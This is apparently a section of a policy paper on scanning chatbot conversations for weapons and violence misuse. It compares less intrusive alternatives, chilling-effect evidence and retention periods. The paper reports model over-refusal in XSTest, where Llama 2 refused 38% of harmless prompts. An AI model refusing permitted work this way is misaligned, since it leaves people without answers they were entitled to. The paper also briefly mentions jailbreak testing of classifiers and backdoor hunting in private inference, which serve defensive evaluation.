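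3. Test combinations, since several weak measures may together match a strong one.

The scores should stay separate. Adding them into a total would let a low price offset a serious intrusion, which the necessity test does not allow.

Assessments most easily go wrong on combinations of measures. Suppose 100 people a year make a serious attempt to get weapons help from a hypothetical model. The model's training to refuse would stop 60 of them, and a real-time classifier on its own would stop 80. The whole system, which adds storage and human review, stops 94. If the model and the classifier fail independently, the classifier stops 80% of the 40 attempts that get past the model, so together they stop 92, and storage and review add only two more.

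But the attempts that get past the model are usually the well-disguised ones, and the classifier may miss those too. In the worst case, it blocks everything the model would have refused and only 20 of the other 40. Together, the model and classifier then stop 80, and storage and review add 14. To find out which case applies, the provider can run its classifier on attacks that got past the model in testing. Without that test, nobody can tell how much storage contributes.

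### Changing the model

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of good refusals and then rewarding the answers that raters prefer. Refusing a request creates no record and doesn't require anyone to read the conversation, so every assessment should start with this alternative.

Refusal training alone gives weak protection against determined attackers. In 2025, Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers with 10,000 automatically written attack prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them through its training alone and more than 95% with the classifiers. The prompts used techniques known to defeat models, so the 14% is weak evidence of how well training handles clumsy requests, and newer models may do better. The gap is still wide enough to show that the weapons classifiers blocked attacks that refusal training missed.

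A developer can also remove dangerous material before training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. The filtering had little effect on the models' performance on other subjects, and they resisted relearning the material over 10,000 steps of further training on it. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and a chatbot with web search can fetch such information itself.

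Filtering does not reduce users' privacy, but it withholds knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. It suits biological threats better than cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in software takes the same skill whether the person means to fix it or exploit it. It does not help prevent planned violence, which requires no special knowledge.

### Blocking without keeping a record

A classifier can stop an answer and then discard both the text and the score, but this design lets an attacker keep trying. Suppose a disguised request has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. Someone who tries 700 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the system locks the account after 20 attempts, the chance is about 2%.

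A lockout needs only a count of an account's blocked requests, not the requests themselves, and the provider can delete the count after a day or a week. Providers should test alternatives like this before they store everyone's text. A lockout would not catch a person who opens new accounts or divides a project into parts that each look innocent, so a provider that stores conversations should be able to show that it is looking for those cases.

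### Narrowing what is scanned

The EDPS advised legislators to confine message scanning to defined subsets of communications. For a chatbot, narrowing scanning by topic limits only what happens after a program has processed a conversation, because the program has to process it to find out that it concerns a topic such as chemistry.

Scanning fewer models reduces the intrusion. The risk that a model will help with weapons depends on what it can do, so a provider can exempt its weakest models from scanning for that risk. According to Anthropic, the bird flu researcher who fell back on its weakest models got mainly clerical help. This option does not help with a violence filter, because an announcement of planned violence is equally serious whichever model receives it.

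A provider can also store conversations only after it flags an account. At the hypothetical provider in the previous section, someone with 1,000 harmless conversations a year had about a 1% chance of a flag that survived the second stage. Storing conversations only after such a flag would therefore affect about 1% of these users each year, while blanket storage affects all of them. But if the system first flags the eighth of someone's twenty conversations about a weapon, investigators never see the first seven.

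Selecting accounts by nationality or employer would be narrower still, but it risks discrimination and may target the wrong users. When Anthropic selected users linked to "adversarial state institutions", most of what it found was ordinary civilian science.

### Summaries of how people use a model

Anthropic's Clio (2024) lets staff study how people use the company's models without reading their conversations. A model briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system drops groups that contain too few people. On about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. *Urania* (2025), from researchers at Google, adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's conversations can change the result.

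Clio found a network of accounts that were using similarly structured prompts to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation necessarily broke the rules. To close the accounts, staff had to trace the summary back to particular users, so in that case the tool preceded an investigation rather than replacing one.

Summaries like Clio's cannot replace a weapons filter. Clio protects privacy by discarding small groups, so it would leave out a lone person seeking a nerve agent. Summaries are more useful for checking the scanning itself. Anthropic used Clio to discover that its classifiers were wrongly flagging job seekers' CVs and Dungeons & Dragons statistics. Without Clio, staff would have learned this by reading people's chats.

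### Identity checks and trusted access

Under trusted access, a provider gives approved people a version of the model with fewer restrictions. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 but fewer restrictions, and Anthropic grants access to it based on what it knows about the customer.

Exempting approved scientists from the filter mainly reduces false positives. At its middle threshold, the hypothetical provider wrongly flagged 1,000 conversations a day and correctly flagged about 8.6. If approved scientists accounted for 600 of the false positives, exempting them would raise precision from about 0.85% to 2.1%. Reviewers would read less than half as much harmless text, and the filter would still catch as much misuse by everyone else.

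Approved users can still be dangerous, or have their passwords stolen by someone who is, so a provider may want to keep some monitoring on the less restricted version. The researchers in Anthropic's biology cases were professionals who had hidden their locations, which suggests that a check on qualifications alone would have let some of them in. Trusted access also favours people with an institution behind them, because a student or an independent security researcher may have an equally good reason to ask but no way to prove it.

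Requiring identity documents from every user is probably not less intrusive than scanning conversations. It would end anonymous use, including for people whose conversations would never trigger a weapons filter but who have much to hide from an employer or a relative.

### Controls outside AI

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. Many companies that make DNA check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Screening these orders interferes with far fewer people than scanning chatbot conversations does, and it can stop an attacker regardless of whether the instructions came from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

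Screening of DNA orders has gaps. In a 2024 test, Edison, Toner and Esvelt disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies sent them. In 2025, a group led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons or microbes grown from natural sources.

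AI providers don't control DNA companies, so they cannot choose to have DNA orders screened instead of scanning conversations. A legislator considering a duty to scan chatbots could require order screening instead, and should compare the two. Better order screening also reduces what a provider's own scanning adds, so the provider has reason to revisit its assessment when the rules on DNA orders change.

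### Conversations the provider cannot read

Confidential processing is meant to let a classifier scan messages without giving the provider access to them. A hardware-isolated zone on the server, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, can decrypt and process a message while the rest of the machine, including its administrators, has access only to encrypted data.

On 13 May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, which uses this method for conversations with its AI in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "no one — not even Meta" can read them. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe how a message travels:

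1. The user's phone asks the server's hardware for a signed certificate of the code running in the enclave. If the code does not match the version Meta has publicly logged, the phone sends nothing.
2. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that only it and the enclave hold. A relay run by another company passes it on. The relay knows who the user is but cannot read the message, and Meta's gateway receives the encrypted message without the user's identity.
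3. The enclave decrypts the message, the model answers, and the enclave encrypts the answer and erases its memory.

This protects users more than a promise not to look, but less than encryption between two phones, where no server ever holds the readable text. Users have to trust the chips, and Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes their limits. AMD does not promise to protect its processors against some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. The Nvidia chips' memory is unencrypted, and so is the link between chips when a model needs several. To protect that link, Meta relies partly on its speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it.

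Mistakes in the software also matter. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found several flaws that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. According to Christakis and Swire, eight of its 28 findings were serious, and one could have let a compromised host read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight. Smaller companies may be less careful. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. A reseller of AI services then disconnected three suppliers, apparently including one that runs only enclaves. This is one case in a tiny sample, but an "enclave" label clearly does not guarantee privacy.

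Some text also leaves by design, because the model writes a search query when it needs current information. The query goes unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search engine. Meta limits these queries to 100 characters each and five per prompt, does not link them to the user's identity, and lets users see them or turn search off. A short query may still reveal a lot about the user, for example if they ask about a rare disease in a small town.

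### Can a classifier run inside?

A classifier can run in an enclave as easily as the model can, because both need only the decrypted text. Meta's design allows for models that classify what users write. It also hides the amount of traffic to these models, because a change in that amount could reveal the result of a classification. The system can therefore refuse a user's request without anyone at Meta learning of the refusal.

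Christakis and Swire name three tools that they understand Meta to use for this. The list is a poor guide to what runs in Incognito Chat, because it comes from a Meta post about Llama 3, an older model, and one of the three, CyberSec Eval 2, is a set of tests rather than a filter. The chatbot's general behaviour is clearer. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that it steers users towards helpful information, then refuses, and "eventually even just stop[s] interacting" (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). Because the enclave keeps nothing after a session, a lockout that lasted into the next one would need a record somewhere else, perhaps on the user's phone.

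Meta cannot see the conversations that the classifier in Incognito Chat scans, which makes the classifier harder to improve. Meta can still measure recall by sending test requests and looking at the replies. But it cannot sample real refusals to estimate how many were mistakes, and it learns of mistaken refusals only when users report a conversation. No public figures show how well the filters work, so an assessor cannot yet say that they protect the public as well as ordinary scanning does.

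### A provider that cannot see cannot intervene

The main objection, as Christakis states it, is that a provider cannot step in to prevent harm if it cannot see the conversation. It can refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but it cannot warn someone a user has just named as a target or review the conversation after an attack. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that the lack of retrievable records leaves an accountability gap, according to Open Magazine's *WhatsApp's Incognito AI Chat Is Here*.

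Christakis and Swire reply that police have more evidence than ever from other sources, such as location records, device data and cloud backups. That is a good answer when police already have a suspect, but it helps much less when the conversation is the only sign that a suspect exists, which is the situation scanning for violence is meant to detect.

Confidential processing, which prevents the provider from reading conversations, also creates a problem with incentives. Lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew, so a provider might choose confidential processing partly to know less and limit its liability. Users would still gain privacy, but responsibility would shift to the design stage, when the provider chooses what its filters refuse. An outside assessor should therefore examine those choices before launch, since there will be few records to examine later.

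In March 2026, before Meta's launch, Christakis proposed a less absolute option called Sealed Mode, which would be clearly labelled and intended for sensitive subjects such as health. The provider would not train on these conversations or use them for advertising. It would delete them quickly, restrict staff access, encrypt them more strongly, and keep any personalisation inside the sealed area. Existing "temporary" chats mostly keep a conversation out of the user's own history, but the provider still receives readable text. Unlike Incognito Chat, a Sealed Mode chat could remember a patient's earlier questions.

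Human review is the part of Sealed Mode that matters most for scanning, and the published versions differ on it. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* allows escalation to human review by exception, under set criteria and with an audit trail. Christakis's later paper with Swire describes an exception that requires the user's consent. A provider that adopts Sealed Mode has to choose between the two versions, because someone planning an attack will not consent. The version with set criteria keeps some ability to intervene, but only if a program can send an alert out of the sealed area.

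### Letting an alert out

In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing for business customers, automated systems compare related conversations, which stay in the customer's own storage or under encryption keys that the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert, investigates, and can share the text to appeal. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for staff to review, because the law requires it to report such material.

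On a strict view, even a one-word alert breaks confidentiality. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, point out that end-to-end encryption protects a message and everything derived from it, so an outsider should not be able to learn even whether it contains a given word. An alert that reads "biological weapons, high severity" reveals far more than that. A company that lets such alerts out should not tell users that nobody can learn anything about their chats. But an alert is clearly less intrusive than having staff read the text, and the necessity test requires only that.

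Detecting a pattern also requires some stored record of it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia observes that the burden of investigation has shifted to the customer rather than disappeared. A bank can give this work to its security team, but a person at home has no such team, which is one reason the design does not transfer easily to consumer chat.

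Confidential processing is spreading among business products. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere now offers it, and *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a pilot with a few business customers in November. Given these examples and Meta's launch, a large provider can no longer dismiss the method as impractical. It can still argue that users give up too much with the consumer version, since Incognito Chat handles only text and forgets each conversation. It can also argue that the method would miss misuse that its present system catches, but it would need evidence for that.

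### The same alternatives for two filters

The table compares each alternative with a full system that scores every conversation, stores it for 30 days and lets staff read flagged ones. The weapons filter is meant to withhold dangerous instructions, while the violence filter is meant to find people who plan to hurt someone so that somebody can stop them.

| Alternative | Intrusion compared with the full system | Weapons filter | Violence filter |
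|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Far less | Stops simple requests, but disguised ones get through | Leaves the danger in place |
| Filtering training data | Far less | Promising for biology, unproven on large models | No effect |
| Real-time blocking with a count of attempts | Less | Strong against repeated requests, weak against split projects | Can offer a crisis line but warns nobody |
| Scanning only the strongest models | Less | Loses little | Misses threats made to other models |
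| Storage only after a flag | Less | Loses the early part of a project | Keeps the threat, loses what led up to it |
| Summaries of use | Less | Misses lone users | Misses lone users |
| Trusted access | Less for approved users, apart from the identity check | Fewer false positives among professionals | No effect |
| DNA screening | Falls only on people who order DNA | Extra barrier to some biological weapons | No effect |
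| Enclave, nothing leaves | Far less | Can withhold answers, cannot link sessions | Warns nobody |
| Enclave with alerts | Less | Can reveal patterns and support account bans | Too little detail for anyone to judge the threat |

For the weapons filter, the less intrusive measures include refusal training, real-time blocking and counting attempts, all of which act when the model is about to answer. Together they may prevent most misuse, so the provider has to justify storage and human review by the projects these measures miss, which are long or split into parts. If the provider has never found such a project in its stored conversations, the case for storing them is weak.

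None of the alternatives would warn a potential victim. A violence filter with that aim may therefore pass the necessity step more easily than a weapons filter, although a person would need to read at least some flagged conversations. Even if no less intrusive method would work, the reading could still be a serious intrusion and the flags could be inaccurate. A provider that reads a hundred private conversations to find one real threat may have no better method, but it still has to show that the benefit justifies the intrusion.

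## Measuring chilling effects and other harm to users

Scanning can harm people whose conversations never trigger a classifier. Someone who thinks a stranger may be reading their messages may decide not to ask about a drug problem, a debt or a violent husband. Avoiding lawful speech or enquiry like this is called a chilling effect. Scanning can also harm users who are flagged by mistake and lose an answer or an account. A provider needs to estimate both harms before it can say whether the benefit of scanning outweighs them.

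### What makes an interference serious

How serious an interference is depends largely on how many people it affects, how intimate the text is, whether a person reads the text, what happens as a result, and whether users could have foreseen the interference.

The number of people affected depends on the stage of scanning. The hypothetical provider in earlier sections scores 100 million conversations a day, initially flags about 100,000 and sends about 1,000 to reviewers. An assessment should report all three numbers.

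Chatbot conversations can be intimate. EFF, an American digital rights group, gives the examples of asking how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. A long conversation also shows why the user is asking, which a search query usually doesn't.

Human review and enforcement each add to the burden on users. A reviewer who reads about a user's marriage has intruded, even if the provider takes no further action. Users can also lose months of work to an automatic account ban without anyone reading their conversations.

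Users need to know what a provider forbids to foresee whether a conversation will be flagged. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had specific rules on developing weapons. Some terms also seemed inconsistent with the products. Under OpenAI's terms, its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. This makes it hard for users to tell which medical questions are allowed.

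### Does it count if only a machine reads?

Some lawyers think that users lose no privacy until a person looks at their messages. Richard Posner, then an American federal judge, argued in 2005 that a computer sifting through intercepted messages does not invade privacy, because it is not sentient and keeps most of them from human readers. American case law on sniffer dogs supports a related argument. The Supreme Court does not treat a dog's sniff of luggage as a search, because it reveals only whether the bag contains illegal drugs. An AI provider can add that its model has to process the text anyway to answer.

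In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that using cameras to check number plates against a police list interferes with the rights of every driver, including those whose plates produce no match. This reversed its 2008 ruling that there was no interference with drivers' rights if the system immediately deleted every plate that didn't match. The CJEU reached a similar result in *La Quadrature du Net*, where it treated automated analysis of communications traffic data as an interference whatever happened to the results.

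The European Court of Human Rights' graded approach to bulk interception fits scanning well. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the court held that privacy rights apply at every stage, but that the interference grows as the process goes on. Intercepting messages and immediately discarding them is not a particularly significant interference, but examining their content is.

The sniffer-dog argument works for matching known abuse images, but not for a classifier that infers violent intent from lawful text. Posner also overlooks that people hold back because of what might happen to them after a flag. Machine reading should therefore count as an interference, but a slight one for each person if the system discards the score and nothing further happens.

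### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

The best-known evidence of chilling effects comes from June 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies.

Penney, a legal scholar, studied the effect on Wikipedia in a 2016 article. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The average after the disclosures was about 19% lower than before. Because an average cannot separate a sudden fall from a slow decline, Penney also fitted this model:

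views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the disclosures + error

The variable "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. β₂ measures the sudden jump, and β₃ measures the change in the monthly trend.

Views fell immediately by more than 30%. An article on Hamas distorted the figures because its traffic surged twice during wars in Gaza. Excluding that article, the immediate fall was just under 25%, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. The trend did not change significantly when the article was included, so the evidence for a lasting chill depends on excluding it, but the sudden fall appears either way.

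English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views that June, so roughly 10 percentage points of the drop in the terrorism articles were specific to them. Penney had no true control group, since the news could reach everyone, but he compared the articles with others on infrastructure, domestic security and popular subjects. Infrastructure articles fell by only 2%. The comparison with domestic security is less clear. In one version, the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles fell by 26% and the security articles by 19%, though the 19% fall was not statistically significant. Correcting for how each month's traffic depends on the previous month's widened the gap to 25% against 7%.

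The study has other weaknesses. According to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), Penney's data covered only desktop views, while readers were moving to phones. His sitewide comparison covered all platforms, so the move to phones could explain part of the difference in long-term trends. But it doesn't explain a sudden drop within a month well, and it should have affected the comparison articles too. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

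### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker looked for the same effect in searches in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015). They collected weekly Google Trends data for all of 2013 on 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term on, among other things, how likely searching for it was to get someone into trouble with the government or a friend. The researchers then compared how searches for more and less sensitive terms changed after the disclosures, allowing for each term's usual popularity and for differences between countries and weeks.

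Searches fell by roughly 10% for terms rated above average for how likely they were to get someone in trouble with the government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis with a false date in June 2012, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. The result also held when they controlled for the number of news stories.

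The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier summary, which Wittes (2014) published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker put the fall in American searches at around 5%. Google Trends gives an index instead of the number of searches, so nobody can calculate from it how many searches people avoided. The threshold for "above average" was also low, because the terms on the government list scored only 1.62 out of 5 for trouble with the government.

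### What people say they would do

*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) reports a March 2014 survey that asked 1,212 American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical situations. 78% said they would be more careful about what they searched for if they knew the government was monitoring online activity, and 65% said the same about monitoring by an internet company.

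Of those surveyed, 77% would search more carefully after a friend posted about receiving a legal warning over online activity, which is almost as strong an effect as government monitoring had. This suggests that a widely reported ban or arrest could affect many of an AI provider's users who have never been flagged.

Answers to hypothetical questions probably overstate how much people change their behavior. In a Pew Research Center survey after the Snowden disclosures, 11% said they had avoided search terms that might attract scrutiny. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 78% who said they would search more carefully, since a person can do that without avoiding a term, but 78% is clearly a poor estimate of how many people would stop asking.

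All this evidence, apart from Penney's question about companies, concerns government surveillance. A chatbot provider cannot prosecute anyone, and users may value its answers enough to accept some monitoring. But conversations can reveal more than a search term, and the provider may report users to the police. The studies make a chilling effect from scanning plausible, but a provider cannot use the 10% figure from Google searches to estimate the effect on its own users.

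### What chatbot users expect

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. On average, they did not expect their conversations to stay private.

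Many respondents discussed sensitive subjects anyway. Forty-seven per cent had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% had asked about personal finances, and about 27% had sought mental health support. These figures cannot rule out a chilling effect, because the survey reached only people who still used ChatGPT at least monthly. It missed anyone who had stopped using it over privacy worries, and it could not show what the remaining users had kept out of their conversations.

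Tran and colleagues also gave each person 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in who received the data, why, and under what conditions. People rated how appropriate the sharing was on a 100-point scale. Ratings were about 4 points lower when users were not told about the collection than when they were asked for consent. When users were told but not asked, ratings did not differ significantly from those with consent. This is useful for scanning because a provider cannot let people opt out of misuse detection but can tell them about it.

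Neither the purpose of sharing nor the recipient had a significant effect on the ratings. Respondents rated sharing conversations to fight terrorism about the same as sharing them to improve the product, and sharing them with a government agency about the same as sharing them with a hospital. The researchers suggest that people may object to sharing whatever the reason, or may care about distinctions that the scenarios did not include. Respondents may also have skimmed after reading many similar paragraphs. The scenarios were about sharing data with others, so they are weak evidence about a provider's own scanning.

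People may not think about privacy while they are busy with a task. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use to Support*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a simulated ChatGPT in two sessions. In the first, the students concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send certain personal details, and they did more to protect the information. The sample is tiny, and all the students had the panel second, so practice may explain some of the change. A provider that finds no chilling effect among its users should still check whether they know about the scanning.

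### Harm to people flagged by mistake

The mildest consequence of a mistaken flag is a refused or weaker answer. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created a test called *XSTest* from 250 harmless prompts. Many contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Llama 2, a model Meta released that year, fully refused 38% of the prompts. Newer models may do much better. The test measured the model's own refusals instead of a separate classifier's flags, but a classifier can make the same mistake. A programmer can rephrase such a question in seconds, but someone asking about a dangerous drug combination may not have time to do so.

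Losing an account can seriously harm a user. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had closed a San Francisco father's account after its software flagged photos he had taken of his young son to show a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, and he lost years of emails and photos as well as his phone number. A person who keeps work or personal records in a chatbot could suffer a similar loss.

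Appeals catch only some of these mistakes. In Penney's 2017 survey, 34% said they would challenge a legal notice they believed was mistaken, 36% would not and 30% didn't know. Among those who would not or were unsure, 81% cited the cost, but 53% wanted to avoid trouble, which would also be a reason not to file a free appeal. Women and younger people were less likely to say they would challenge a notice.

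Suppose a provider closes 1,000 accounts, 200 of them by mistake. If 34% of the wrongly banned users appeal and reviewers correct three-quarters of those mistakes, the provider restores 51 accounts. It could then report an error rate of about 5% when the true rate is 20%. To estimate the true rate, the provider needs independent reviewers to check a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

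### Who is flagged most

A classifier can have a low overall error rate but a high one for a small group. Suppose biologists account for 1% of harmless conversations and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of theirs, but only 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is about 0.1%. A biologist who has 200 harmless conversations a year can expect ten false flags a year, while another user with the same number can expect one every ten years.

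The very broad biology filter on Fable 5 put this kind of burden on biologists, and security researchers have a similar problem because their requests resemble attackers'. Davidson and colleagues found that providers' terms also leave it unclear what researchers in security, computational social science and psychology may do. They studied the terms rather than classifier flags, so their findings show that these researchers face uncertainty but don't measure how often classifiers stop them.

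A user's dialect or language can also affect a classifier's accuracy. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. One cause was the way people had labelled the training examples. A weapons classifier learns from different examples, so the figure doesn't apply to it, but the provider should test for the same problem. A classifier that performs poorly in a language can also miss more misuse, in which case speakers of that language get fewer false flags but less protection.

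Novelists and people in distress are also at risk, because a classifier that reads only a short passage could mistake what they write for a plan for violence. A crime writer may describe a murder in detail, and someone who has been attacked may fantasise about revenge.

### Deterring misuse without deterring lawful use

Scanning may also discourage people who want help with a crime, which is a benefit. Frederick Schauer, whose work on free speech Penney draws on, applied the idea of a chilling effect to lawful activity because laws are supposed to deter unlawful acts, such as threats.

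A provider cannot measure how well scanning deters misuse by counting how many fewer people ask about a dangerous subject. Suppose the hypothetical provider's users have 200,000 conversations a day about poisons, and a prominent notice about scanning reduces that number by 5%, or 10,000 conversations. The provider has only 10 real attempts a day to get weapons help, so even if the notice deterred all of them, at least 9,990 of the lost conversations were lawful. Evidence of deterrence has to come from what known offenders do, such as whether banned users return or move to another model.

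Scanning could do harm even when it succeeds in deterring conversations about violence. Someone with violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot but still have them. The provider would then lose a warning, and the person might lose a conversation that could have calmed them down.

### A measurement plan

A provider can measure chilling effects better than Penney or Marthews and Tucker could, because it controls when users learn about the scanning.

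1. **Stagger the notices.** Randomly divide users into groups and show each group a prominent reminder in a different month, explaining that software checks conversations and staff may read some of them. Everyone keeps the privacy information that the law requires throughout.
2. **Choose the topics in advance.** Include sensitive but lawful subjects, such as abortion, addiction, debt, domestic abuse and protest, along with neutral ones such as cooking. A summary tool such as Anthropic's Clio can count the conversations on each topic.
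3. **Count everyone who started.** If the provider leaves out people who quit after the notice, it will miss those who reacted most strongly. It should also record moves to temporary chats and ask a sample of users whether they left anything out.
4. **Continue for several months.** A reaction may fade, or grow as the news spreads.
5. **Test for unequal errors.** Write the same harmless requests in different languages and dialects, and in the style of a novelist, a nurse or a security researcher. Compare how often the classifier flags each version.

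The main result is the difference between users who have seen the notice and those who have not yet seen it. Suppose the first group's conversations on sensitive lawful topics fall from 80 to 74 per 1,000 users a day, while the second group's fall from 80 to 79. The notice has reduced these conversations by about 6%, from 79 to 74. If conversations on neutral topics fell just as much, the notice discouraged people from using the chatbot in general, which is also a harm.

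Large providers have enough users to detect small effects. If 8% of conversations concern the chosen topics, a study with about 70,000 conversations in each group, each from a different person, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7.6% at the usual 5% significance level. The provider would need more conversations if some came from the same person, because repeat conversations add less information.

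The provider should decide before the test how it will interpret the results. It could treat a fall of 5% or more as serious if the margin of error excludes zero, and conclude that the effect is small only if the whole margin lies within 1% of no change. A margin running from a 9% fall to a 3% rise would be inconclusive, and the provider should not report it as "no chilling effect". To check for unequal errors, it could investigate any group whose harmless requests the classifier flags at more than twice the average rate. These limits are judgements, but setting them early keeps the provider from choosing limits to fit its results.

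If the test finds a serious chilling effect, the provider could turn off human review for a random group of users, tell them it has done so, and see whether their lawful conversations recover. A recovery would give the provider a reason to restrict human review. Making the notice harder to find might also bring lawful conversations back, but only by keeping users from learning who may read what they write.

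## Limiting how long conversations are kept and how governments obtain them

Retention means keeping conversations, flags or scores after a conversation has ended. It is a separate burden on users from scanning, because a stored conversation can reach people who had nothing to do with the scanning, such as a detective, an opposing lawyer or a thief. A provider therefore needs a separate reason for it. For example, a weapons filter serves its purpose within seconds by withholding an answer, so a provider that keeps the question for two years has to explain why it needs it for that long.

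The best reason to keep conversations is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. That justifies keeping them for about as long as a pattern takes to emerge, but not after a reviewer has found them harmless.

### What the main providers keep

The table compares the retention periods for consumer chats in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

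| What the provider keeps | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | No fixed limit, but the user can delete them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No figure, but up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat |
| Temporary chats | No separate figure | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
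| Flagged chats | Up to 2 years | No figure | No figure for flags, but up to 3 years after human review |
| Risk scores | Up to 7 years | No figure | No figure |

These periods are defaults, and all three companies allow exceptions for security or legal reasons. Other companies' limits can be looser. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six large American developers as of May 2025 and found that some kept chats indefinitely.

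Anthropic's two-year retention period starts when an automated system flags a chat as a violation. The published rule does not require a reviewer to agree, so as written it also covers false positives. The classifier's scores can be kept five years longer than the text. Once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether the classifier was right, so the user cannot effectively contest the score.

A 30-day safety period mainly affects people who delete a chat or use a temporary one, because the provider keeps saved chats anyway. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for 30 days for safety purposes, while Google keeps them for 72 hours to answer the user and to protect the service and the public. An assessor at OpenAI should ask what misuse the company has uncovered by keeping these chats 27 days longer.

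OpenAI already limits what it keeps for some businesses and developers. By default, it keeps prompts, answers and classifier outputs from its API for up to 30 days. Customers with zero retention are exempt, but OpenAI can place them under "Safety Retention" to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and review the content that its classifiers flag, while the rest of the customer's text remains under zero retention. A provider that stores everyone's text should explain why it could not keep only flagged content instead.

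### How a daily flow becomes a stock

A retention period sounds modest until someone multiplies it by the traffic:

stock = conversations added per day × days kept

The formula holds once the system has run for the whole period and traffic is steady. The table applies it to the hypothetical provider from earlier sections, which handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 10 are real attempts to get help with a weapon.

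| What the provider keeps | Conversations in storage | Real attempts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, for 30 days | 3 billion | 300 |
| All 100,000 daily first-stage flags, for two years | 73 million | 6,900 |
| The 1,000 or so daily flags that survive the second stage, for two years | 740,000 | 6,200 |
| The same flags, but deleting false ones after a week | 13,000 | 6,200 |

Keeping all first-stage flags instead of only the second-stage ones stores about 72 million more conversations, of which about 700 are real attempts. That is roughly 100,000 harmless conversations for each additional real attempt. If the provider kept the scores of its first-stage flags for seven years, it would hold about 256 million scores.

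The last row shows the improvement with the smallest drawback. If reviewers clear the false positives within a week and the provider then deletes them, the stock of retained conversations falls by about 98% without losing any confirmed case. A provider may want to keep some cleared conversations to improve its classifier, but a small random sample would be enough.

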